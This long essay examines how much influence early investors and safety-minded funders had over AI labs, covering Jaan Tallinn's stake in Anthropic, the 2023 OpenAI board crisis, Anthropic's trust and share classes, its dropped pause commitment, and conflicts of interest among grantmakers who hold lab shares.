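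Tallinn complained that the labs worried about AI in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the worry. Signing would have been a small concession for Anthropic. The letter called for all the labs to stop together, so signing did not commit anyone to stopping alone, and Elon Musk signed it even though he has his own AI company. If Tallinn's shares and his long acquaintance with Dario Amodei were not enough to get Anthropic to sign, they probably would not have been enough to get a larger concession.

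The letter was an imperfect test, though. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that the institute had debated the length of the pause and had chosen six months partly to make clear that no pause was feasible without government intervention. So the organisers did not really expect the labs to stop. They could still have hoped for signatures, and Tallinn's disappointment suggests that he did. There is also no sign that he used his position as a shareholder to do more than ask in public, like everybody else.

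He did not think less of Anthropic's intentions afterwards. He still called it far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and he praised Constitutional AI, its method of constraining a model with written principles. But he said the company was dealing with dangerous technology and that he wasn't sure anyone should be. This is a problem for the influence argument even when the donor has picked well, because the most careful lab in a race may still take risks that its own investor considers too high.

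Tallinn concluded that the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power that labs may use to train new models. A cap would apply to every lab, so no company would fall behind its rivals by complying, and it would not depend on anyone's goodwill towards an investor. Semafor's reporter objected that dangerous AI might soon need only a laptop. A fixed cap would then be useless, but a government could lower the cap as training became more efficient, and in the meantime the cap would still limit the largest models.

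### Tallinn's strategy since 2023

In 2025 the institute organised a second letter, opposing any rush to build superintelligence without wide support from scientists and the public. By then Tallinn had largely moved away from trying to influence labs as an investor. He told Hsu that he had focused for a while on legislators, approaching them directly and through the institute. That effort had achieved little with the current US administration, so he was now trying to build public demand for rules to make it easier for politicians to act. In September 2026 he spent a week at the United Nations General Assembly explaining the risks of AI, according to ERR.

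None of this work requires a stake in a lab, except perhaps as a way to pay for it. His influence at Anthropic had also declined. He said that each stakeholder counted for less as the company and its board expanded, and that events there moved too quickly for someone who did not live nearby to follow. When Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay its very capable Mythos model in the spring of 2026, he answered "not directly".

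He nevertheless regarded that delay as the first serious exception to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves. He was also encouraged that Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both called for some kind of slowdown at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. Tallinn had invested early in both men's labs, and their position was now fairly close to the 2023 letter's.

Years of conversation with Tallinn may have contributed to that, but he did not claim they had. He gave two reasons why a lab's leader might talk about extinction. One is sincere concern, which he thinks many leaders have. The other is recruitment, since talented researchers take the danger seriously and are reluctant to work for someone who dismisses it. If recruitment matters that much, a lab's staff have more influence over its leaders than a small shareholder does, and the events at OpenAI also suggest this.

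### From Karnofsky's seat to Toner's vote

By November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

Toner joined the board the year Holden Karnofsky left, which makes her the closest thing to a successor in the seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant. The connection was personal, not contractual. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, he said he had "vague knowledge of that", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025. He had served with her for two years, so she evidently did not present herself as the grantmaker's representative.

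Toner's vote still mattered, because a majority of six directors is four, and Sutskever and the three independents made exactly four. With an ally of Altman in her place, the vote would have been tied. If Karnofsky did help to bring her onto the board, a grant made in 2017 contributed to Altman's removal.

Open Philanthropy's network did not start the affair, however. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The evidence came mostly from Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, both senior insiders with no known tie to Open Philanthropy.

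OpenAI's lawyer also had Sutskever confirm that Toner was connected to Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed removing her, and at one point he supported the idea.

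*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to leave. Toner therefore had personal grounds for distrusting Altman a few weeks before she voted to dismiss him. This does not mean she was acting for Anthropic. Sutskever, who had criticized her article, also wanted Altman removed.

### The dismissal and the reversal

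Bloomberg reports that Sutskever had been thinking about the problems with Altman's leadership for about a year. At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in it. Sutskever sent the memo only to those directors, by disappearing email, because he believed that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them.

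The directors themselves complained largely about not being told things. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. McCauley testified that Altman was not open enough with the board for its unusual structure to work. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court about the directors' accusations, Altman mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

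According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, the board voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November. It announced the dismissal the next day. It also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. The board said publicly that it had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples.

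Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme situations in which that was true, but he was certain that this was not one of them.

He also testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, that Toner seemed to him the most supportive, and that it did not go ahead because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. The merger made some sense because the directors considered Anthropic safer, but it was bound to look terrible to OpenAI's staff, who would have been joining a competitor run by former colleagues.

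Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she was also in touch with him about his return. Fortune (2026) reports that when he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad". The board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, its second interim chief executive in a few days.

On Monday 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. By Wednesday the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. By then Sutskever had come to support Altman's return.

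### Did the board ever have the power to win?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives one explanation of the crisis. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way companies give up their social commitments under pressure to make money. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by keeping investors away from the board. But the chapter argues that OpenAI had meanwhile given large financial stakes to its employees and to Microsoft, "superstakeholders" it could not operate without. The chapter describes its account as speculative.

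The employees stood to lose a great deal of money if Altman did not come back. They had rarely been able to sell their shares, and investors were about to buy some from them. After the dismissal, those investors began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale, a secondary purchase by the venture firm Thrive Capital, went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter gives the rise in the value of their equity as nearly 300%, but the correct figure from those valuations is about 176%.

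Microsoft's power came from its computers as well as its money. Much of its roughly $13 billion investment was reportedly credits for its own cloud service. Five months before his dismissal, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut the lab off from its servers, so the directors could have known how exposed they were.

Others think the board had enough power and used it badly. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and that the board was inexperienced. His memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he had not checked her account with the other people involved, including the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented. He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

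A more specific public explanation of the dismissal might well have changed some minds. The claim about the safety board was serious, and employees who had joined OpenAI because of its mission would have wanted to know about it. They heard only that Altman had not been candid, which could mean almost anything. Toner said that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission, but not until December, when it was too late to help.

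The directors had a reason for secrecy before the vote. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have shut the discussions down, they could not safely consult employees or Microsoft. But this does not excuse their silence over the weekend after the vote, when they had nothing left to hide from Altman except perhaps the names of the people who had complained about him.

The employees' threat was also weaker than it looked. Anyone who went to Microsoft would probably have given up the share sale, and their shares might have become worthless. The threat made financial sense mainly because it was likely to work. If the board had lined up a respected successor and secured Microsoft's neutrality, it might have survived until Monday, and by then some of the 770 employees might have hesitated.

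But even if the board had prepared well and explained itself, its last resort would have been to let OpenAI fall apart, as Toner's remark implied. This would have done little to slow AI down if the same researchers had carried on at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anybody. Like an investor whose money is easy to replace, the directors could refuse to cooperate, but the work would continue elsewhere under people less interested in their concerns.

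The board's poor preparation probably explains why it lost within five days. Even with better preparation, it is doubtful that the directors could have won in the long run, because the staff and Microsoft had so much power.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes a paper in which Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom its parent company Unilever could not easily remove, refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and heavy losses in its market value, Unilever gave that partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried points out that Altman is still in charge of OpenAI, while leading safety researchers and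 the directors who cared about safety are gone.

This is a fair description of what followed, but it doesn't show that the dismissal caused all of it. Toner might have lost her seat anyway, since Altman and Sutskever had already discussed removing her. Sutskever and Murati distrusted Altman before the vote and might have left even without it. The dismissal most likely sped up departures that were already coming, and it deprived the remaining safety-minded directors of whatever influence they would have had in the meantime.

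### What a donor could ask for with a board seat

If the superstakeholder account is right, a board seat loses value as the lab grows. Karnofsky's vote was worth most before 2019, when donations funded OpenAI and its employees had no shares to protect. By 2023 Microsoft had put in more than 400 times what Open Philanthropy had given. A donor who accepts this account should bargain at the start for lasting protections, such as a rule that computing contracts must continue if the board replaces the chief executive. Few labs would agree to that for $30 million, and a donor who can't get such terms should probably not pay much for the seat.

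If the board lost mainly through inexperience, a donor can do more, and at little expense. Directors could have their own lawyers and the right to question staff without going through the chief executive. They could insist on seeing safety reviews before a launch, and agree in advance on a successor and on what they would tell employees after a dismissal. The donor would also need to choose someone with experience running a board, even if that person knows less about AI safety.

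On either account, it matters how well the board was informed. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former director, that the board had expressed extreme concern about the release of ChatGPT without adequate communication. Directors who learn about a product from social media can't make it safer before release, however many votes they have. Their main remedy is then to dismiss the chief executive, and a board that tries this and fails is unlikely to get a second chance.

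A donor should also avoid naming a director with close ties to a competing lab. Open Philanthropy could hardly have foreseen in 2017 how closely the people around it would become tied to Anthropic. But by 2023, those ties gave Altman's supporters an easy way to question Toner's motives, whether or not their doubts were justified.

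## Who controls Anthropic and what early investors could influence, 2021–2026

An investor who leads a start-up's funding round usually takes a seat on its board. The seat helps protect the investor's money, as Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first round but did not take a seat. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy instead, and told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

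Muehlhauser fit that description. He had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Tallinn had funded for years. But Tallinn may not have been responsible for his appointment. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so the founders had their own reasons to trust someone from Open Philanthropy.

Tallinn may also have attended board meetings himself. A copy of an encyclopedia article lists him as a board observer, who would hear about plans early but have no vote. The article is weak evidence, though such a role would fit his remark to Steve Hsu that each stakeholder had less influence as the board grew.

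When Muehlhauser joined the board does not seem to be public. By 2023 he was serving with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. If the Amodeis voted together, he needed Razavi's support to reach a tie, which was enough to block a proposal but not to pass one.

He left in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors*, he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He later explained that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. One critic replied that if sitting on Anthropic's board was incompatible with calling for strong regulation, something was wrong at Anthropic. That worry is reasonable, but a more innocent explanation is that when a director of one lab campaigns for rules that bind all labs, rivals can easily accuse him of trying to hurt the competition.

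Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, joined the board as Muehlhauser left. A year later, Netflix chairman Reed Hastings became its fifth member (Los Angeles Times, *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic then added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and, in April 2026, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. All four had made their careers in large companies, and none came from AI safety research. Tallinn's representation on the board had lasted three years at most.

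### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023 to keep the company to its mission, appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan to the company's board. The trust has places for five trustees, who earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. This gives Anthropic some say in who is supposed to oversee it, but early investors have no formal role in the choice.

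The trust's power over the board grew in stages. In December 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic expected this to rise to three. Critics complained that the trust was slow to fill even its first seat, which eventually went to Kreps. One defender noted that there was no deadline and said it was worth taking a few months to find the right person.

An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The trust can, however, elect and remove the directors, who can dismiss a chief executive. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and customers during the OpenAI crisis that the same could not happen at Anthropic. OpenAI's directors had no duty to seek profits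 for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's must take shareholders' interests into account.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed and told TheWrap that she could see it happening there. She seems to be right about the legal power, since a board majority chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei if it believed this served the company and its mission. But directors who have to consider shareholders may be less likely to try.

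The trust had closer ties to AI safety when it began than it has now. Its first members included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny, whom observers also considered an AI safety expert. Both had left by the end of May 2024. Zach Robinson, who, like Christiano, had links to effective altruism, left in early 2026.

UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying a Fortune report, names four trustees in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was still vacant. Stubbs has written about AI models giving different answers to the same question, which makes research that uses them hard to reproduce.

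Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members know about some ways AI could cause harm, such as war and economic disruption, but they have much less experience with the danger that worries Tallinn most, people losing control of an AI system.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before Anthropic listed its shares, a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite the rules of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large that majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that shareholders could override the trust whenever they liked, and warned that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper.

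Anthropic answered part of this worry by explaining that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so they would not count towards the majority. This also gave the other shareholders' votes more weight. Tallinn and the other early backers could have helped protect the trust by voting against a change, though there is no sign that such a vote took place.

The early backers may also have helped the trust by allowing it to be created. A company normally needs its shareholders' approval to create a class of shares with special powers over the board, and investors who cared only about profit might have fought a plan that would eventually let the trust choose most of the directors. Accepting that plan may be the most useful thing Anthropic's first investors did for the company's governance, although the founders designed the trust and there is no public evidence that any investor asked for it.

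According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees have been able to overrule the trust since the listing if they act together. OpenAI's staff defeated its board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote in addition to that threat.

### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to its November 2026 prospectus. The classes separate profit rights from voting rights, and the right to vote on ordinary matters from the right to choose most of the directors.

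| Class | Main holders | Votes on general matters | Other powers | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google | None, unless the law requires it | None | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% | None | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on limited special matters | No |

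The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the share's weight adjusts as Anthropic issues new shares, so it always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, so four co-founders can settle a general vote but Dario Amodei can't do so alone.

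General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust elects at least four members of a seven-member board, and the founders can decide who fills the remaining seats.

In its filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned that their decisions might conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A safety-minded investor might welcome the founders' control because it protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to cut corners, but it protects the founders equally well from shareholders who want the company to be more careful.

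The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust could keep its power to choose most directors. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

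Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, all in Class N shares. These shares have no votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon can't gain votes by keeping its stake, because Class N shares become ordinary Class A shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer (Infobae, *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic*, 2026).

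Amazon and Google also have power over Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and $111 billion on Google's, and it needs their computers to train and run its models, much as OpenAI needed Microsoft's in 2023. An early investor with a small stake has no comparable leverage.

### What a holder of about 1% can decide

Suppose a shareholder owns a fraction $a$ of the Class A shares. All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general votes, so the shareholder's part of the vote is

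$$v = 0.499a.$$

Someone with 1% of Class A has about 0.5% of the vote. Tallinn probably has more. Forbes' estimate of $15.6 billion, which CzechCrunch reports, comes to about 188 million shares at $83 each. According to Financial Express, each co-founder's roughly 240 million shares make up 3.2% of Class A, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares in all. If Tallinn's shares are all in Class A, his part of the general vote is

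$$\frac{188\text{ million}}{7.5\text{ billion}} \times 49.9\% \approx 1.25\%.$$

| Holder | Share of Class A | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 1% of Class A | 1% | 0.5% |
| Tallinn, using Forbes' estimate | About 2.5% | About 1.25% |
| One co-founder's own shares | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| All seven co-founders' own shares | About 22% | About 11% |
| Founder LLC | None | 50.1% |

Tallinn owns nearly as many shares as a co-founder, but he has no vote inside Founder LLC. Even if every other holder of Class A shares voted with him, including the founders with their own shares, Founder LLC would outvote them 50.1% to 49.9%. His share of the general vote would also fall to about 0.8% if Amazon and Google sold all their shares to outsiders, because the number of Class A shares would grow by about half.

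Tallinn could affect the result in one unusual case. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, the Class F vote generally follows the way Class A holders have split, provided enough of them take part. Class A holders then decide the matter, and his 2.5% could tip a very close vote. This will not happen often, because the seven founders have worked together for years.

Tallinn can also go to court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over this duty if they hold shares worth at least $2 million, and Tallinn would easily qualify. But the law gives directors wide discretion, and a court is unlikely to find that no reasonable director could have chosen to release a model a few months early.

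His leverage was probably greater at the start, though he could never have outvoted the founders. If he had invested his entire estimated $60 million in the first round, he would have owned less than 10% of a company worth $623 million. His best chance was to bargain. Early investors commonly obtain vetoes over certain major decisions, as Fan and Nguyen note, and he could have asked for one over weakening the company's safety rules. The terms of the round are private, so he may have asked for more than the public record shows.

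That opportunity is long gone. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so no investor could threaten it by refusing to put in another $60 million.

### Delayed Claude and safety research

Investors can also influence a company without votes. Tallinn mostly wanted to be around and talk to people, and a founder may take advice from someone who has no power over him. Evidence of this influence would have to come from what Anthropic did, especially when it gave something up.

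The delay of the first Claude, which Tallinn attributed to safety concerns, is the best early example. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had more than 100 million users within two months. Anthropic might have won some of those users by releasing Claude first.

The founders had strong reasons of their own to wait, having left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn did not claim to have persuaded them. The investors made waiting easier, since Anthropic had plenty of money after its 2022 round and did not urgently need customers. A venture firm might have wanted revenue sooner. Most of that money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, though, so Tallinn can take little of the credit for making waiting easier.

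The early investors paid for Anthropic's safety research, but they backed people who were already committed to it. Christopher Olah, who leads the work on understanding what happens inside AI models, is one of the seven co-founders. The investors could claim to have caused the research only if Anthropic would otherwise have gone without the money or taken it from someone who insisted that it put products first.

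Staff may have had more influence than shareholders. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. If Anthropic became careless about safety, it might lose people like him to another lab. Tallinn could sell his shares in protest once their lock-up ends, but somebody else would buy them.

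### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. The original 2023 policy included a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. That promise was the closest thing Anthropic had to the pause that Tallinn's Future of Life Institute had asked for that year, except that Anthropic had promised to stop even if nobody else did.

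In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which may help outsiders judge what Anthropic is doing but do not oblige it to stop.

Anthropic argues that a lab that stops alone may just lose its place to a less careful rival. This is a serious argument, and Tallinn told Hsu much the same. He prefers a government limit on all the labs at once. Anthropic also supports some government oversight, but it kept the freedom to carry on in the meantime.

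The new condition removes the promise to pause in a close race, when the pressure to skip safeguards is strongest and the promise would be most useful. Anthropic would lose little by pausing when it is far ahead. The old promise might have failed under the same pressure, so dropping it may have changed Anthropic's conduct less than it seems. But an investor who had hoped to make the company safer lost the clearest standard for holding it to account.

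There is no public sign that any early investor asked for the rewrite or tried to prevent it. Muehlhauser had left the board almost two years earlier, and Christiano and Matheny had left the trust. Later investors had far more money at stake and might have disliked the idea of a pause, but there is no evidence that they pressed for the rewrite either. Anthropic's fear of falling behind could explain the decision without any pressure from investors.

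The change counts against the influence argument mainly because the early backers had secured no power to stop it. Tallinn could not have demanded in 2021 that Anthropic keep a policy it had not yet written, but he could have sought a general right to be consulted, or a rule requiring the trust's approval before the company weakened any published safety commitment. Such a rule might have worked badly, since a lab sometimes has good reasons to revise its safety policies, but it would have forced the founders to persuade someone else first.

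Anthropic's position later in 2026 was similar. It agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Two directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, now form a safety and risk committee, which Fan and Nguyen had proposed that the law require of AI start-ups. The committee gives safety a regular place in the board's work, though neither member specializes in AI safety.

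Recursive self-improvement was the idea that did most to persuade Tallinn that AI was dangerous. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus makes that process the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

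## Conflicts of interest when safety grants depend on lab shares, 2024–2026

Owning shares in Anthropic may have changed how Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the groups they fund treat the company, though buying the shares gave the two men little power over it.

If a charitable foundation expects to fund future grants by selling its shares in a lab, it can plan to give more when the share price rises. A scandal at the lab, or a law that delays its products, would cut the foundation's budget. The foundation's staff and applicants know this. A grantmaker choosing between two good proposals may be slightly less keen on the one that criticizes the lab. An applicant may remove the criticism before submitting the proposal, even if the foundation would happily have funded it, and outsiders then have no rejection to examine.

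The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the foundation's money is in the lab. If lab shares make up a fraction $w$ of its assets and their price falls by a fraction $q$, then

$$\text{fraction of assets lost} = wq.$$

If the lab's share price halves, a foundation with 5% of its assets in the lab loses 2.5% of its assets, which it would hardly notice, while a foundation with half its assets in the lab loses a quarter of them.

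A funder is biased if its lab shares change its decisions, and it appears biased if a reasonable outsider can't rule this out. Even a fair funder can appear biased, and policymakers may then ignore good research because its funder stands to gain from the conclusion. Actual bias is much harder to establish than the appearance of it, since nobody can see what the funder would have done without the shares.

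### Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer

*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, November 2025) reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle "to reinvest its returns". A spokesperson later said the couple did this to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz as saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." It dates the transfer to early 2025, citing Forbes.

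It is not clear which foundation he meant. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. The obvious candidate is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Its latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not mention Anthropic. But the filing lists private holdings under general headings, so these could include the shares.

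The transfer removes the couple's personal gain, apart from any tax deduction, but their charitable budget still depends on Anthropic's share price. They seem to care more about grants than about personal wealth, so they may want that price to rise just as much as before.

The stake has also grown much more valuable. At Anthropic's 2025 valuation of $183 billion, $500 million would have bought about 0.27% of the company. Later share sales would have diluted that to roughly 0.22%, worth about $3.3 billion at KSL's figure of $1.5 trillion for the stock market debut. Forbes later put the donated stake at up to 0.8%, which would be worth $12 billion. The table assumes that the couple's other charitable assets stayed at $10.1 billion and that this figure excludes the Anthropic shares.

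| Estimated Anthropic stake | Share of charitable assets | Loss if the shares halve |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion, November 2025 | 5% | 2% |
| $3.3 billion, low estimate at listing | 25% | 12% |
| $12 billion, high estimate at listing | 54% | 27% |

Moskovitz also has a personal fortune of about $10 billion, most of which the couple intend to give away. Counting it lowers the percentages at listing to between 14% and 37%. Even so, the incentive grew from negligible at the time of the transfer to large within two years, although they had bought nothing more.

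### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that he became a "member of technical staff" under chief science officer Jared Kaplan and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on safety planning for highly advanced systems. Open Philanthropy had disclosed his ties to the Amodeis in 2017, but by 2025 his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president, and she and her brother owned stakes in the company.

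He went on to lead the policy rewrite that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026. He argued for the policy in public, favouring measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. But a pause could have cost his household a lot of money, which is a conflict of interest even if he was right about the policy. Almost anyone senior enough to lead the work would also have owned Anthropic shares, so the company could have avoided the conflict only by giving outsiders a real say.

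The new policy recommends that labs have independent bodies review their safety claims, and these bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself pointed out that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares might therefore still depend on Anthropic's share price through its donors.

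### The critics' case

A commenter on an effective altruism forum argued that a whole movement can have a conflict of interest if its members believe that their allies hold vast wealth in one company and hope they will spend it on the movement's goals. Such a movement might treat Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI, or shade its policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. People might also hold back criticism for fear of a donor's reaction, whether or not the donor would mind.

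The commenter added that he would not treat effective altruists as a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Those conflicts do little harm because effective altruists don't work on either subject, but many work on AI safety. Once outsiders know about the Anthropic shares, the movement has to show that the shares don't influence its proposals, which is hard in a technical field. OpenAI would have good reason to keep raising the subject.

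The conflict-of-interest argument applies best to organisations that would struggle to replace Moskovitz or Tallinn as a donor. Many people in the movement receive nothing from either, so it would be unfair to treat everyone as equally conflicted.

Some critics think this bias already affects grants. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reports that she has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Another observer had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded few attempts to change policy, and that these mostly pursued policies Anthropic supported.

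Both observations have an innocent explanation. Coefficient may think that PauseAI's campaigns don't work. Its staff and Anthropic's founders also come from the same small circle and agreed about much of AI policy before the shares were worth anything. The case that the shares influence Coefficient would be stronger if it had become less willing to fund Anthropic's critics as the stake grew, or if it were consistently softer on Anthropic than funders with similar views and no shares. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

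Critics outside the movement make different accusations. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed and thought Clark and Dario Amodei sincerely believed what they said.

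A year later the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for alarming journalism about AI and for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos relayed the claim without checking it. METR says it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company, though labs let it use their models for free. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR also questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The criticism is some evidence of METR's independence, but only mild evidence, since its conclusion still suited Anthropic.

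The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that a network of effective altruist funders and nonprofits planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Much of its evidence is shared funders, past jobs and political donations, which show that the people involved know one another but not that they were working for Anthropic.

Elmore thinks the money makes safety groups too gentle with the labs, while the Stanford Review says it pays for an effort to hold the labs back. They are partly discussing different donors, since Elmore's complaint is about Coefficient and the Review's includes Tallinn. It is also unclear whether a compulsory slowdown would benefit Anthropic's shareholders, because it could protect the company's lead over smaller rivals or delay the sales that its share price depends on.

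### Grants to Anthropic's critics

The best reply to these concerns is that Tallinn, a large Anthropic shareholder, does fund criticism of Anthropic. The Stanford Review reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, supports the advocacy group Encode. In July 2026 Encode helped organise an open letter in which 1,300 lab employees asked the government to slow the automation of AI research.

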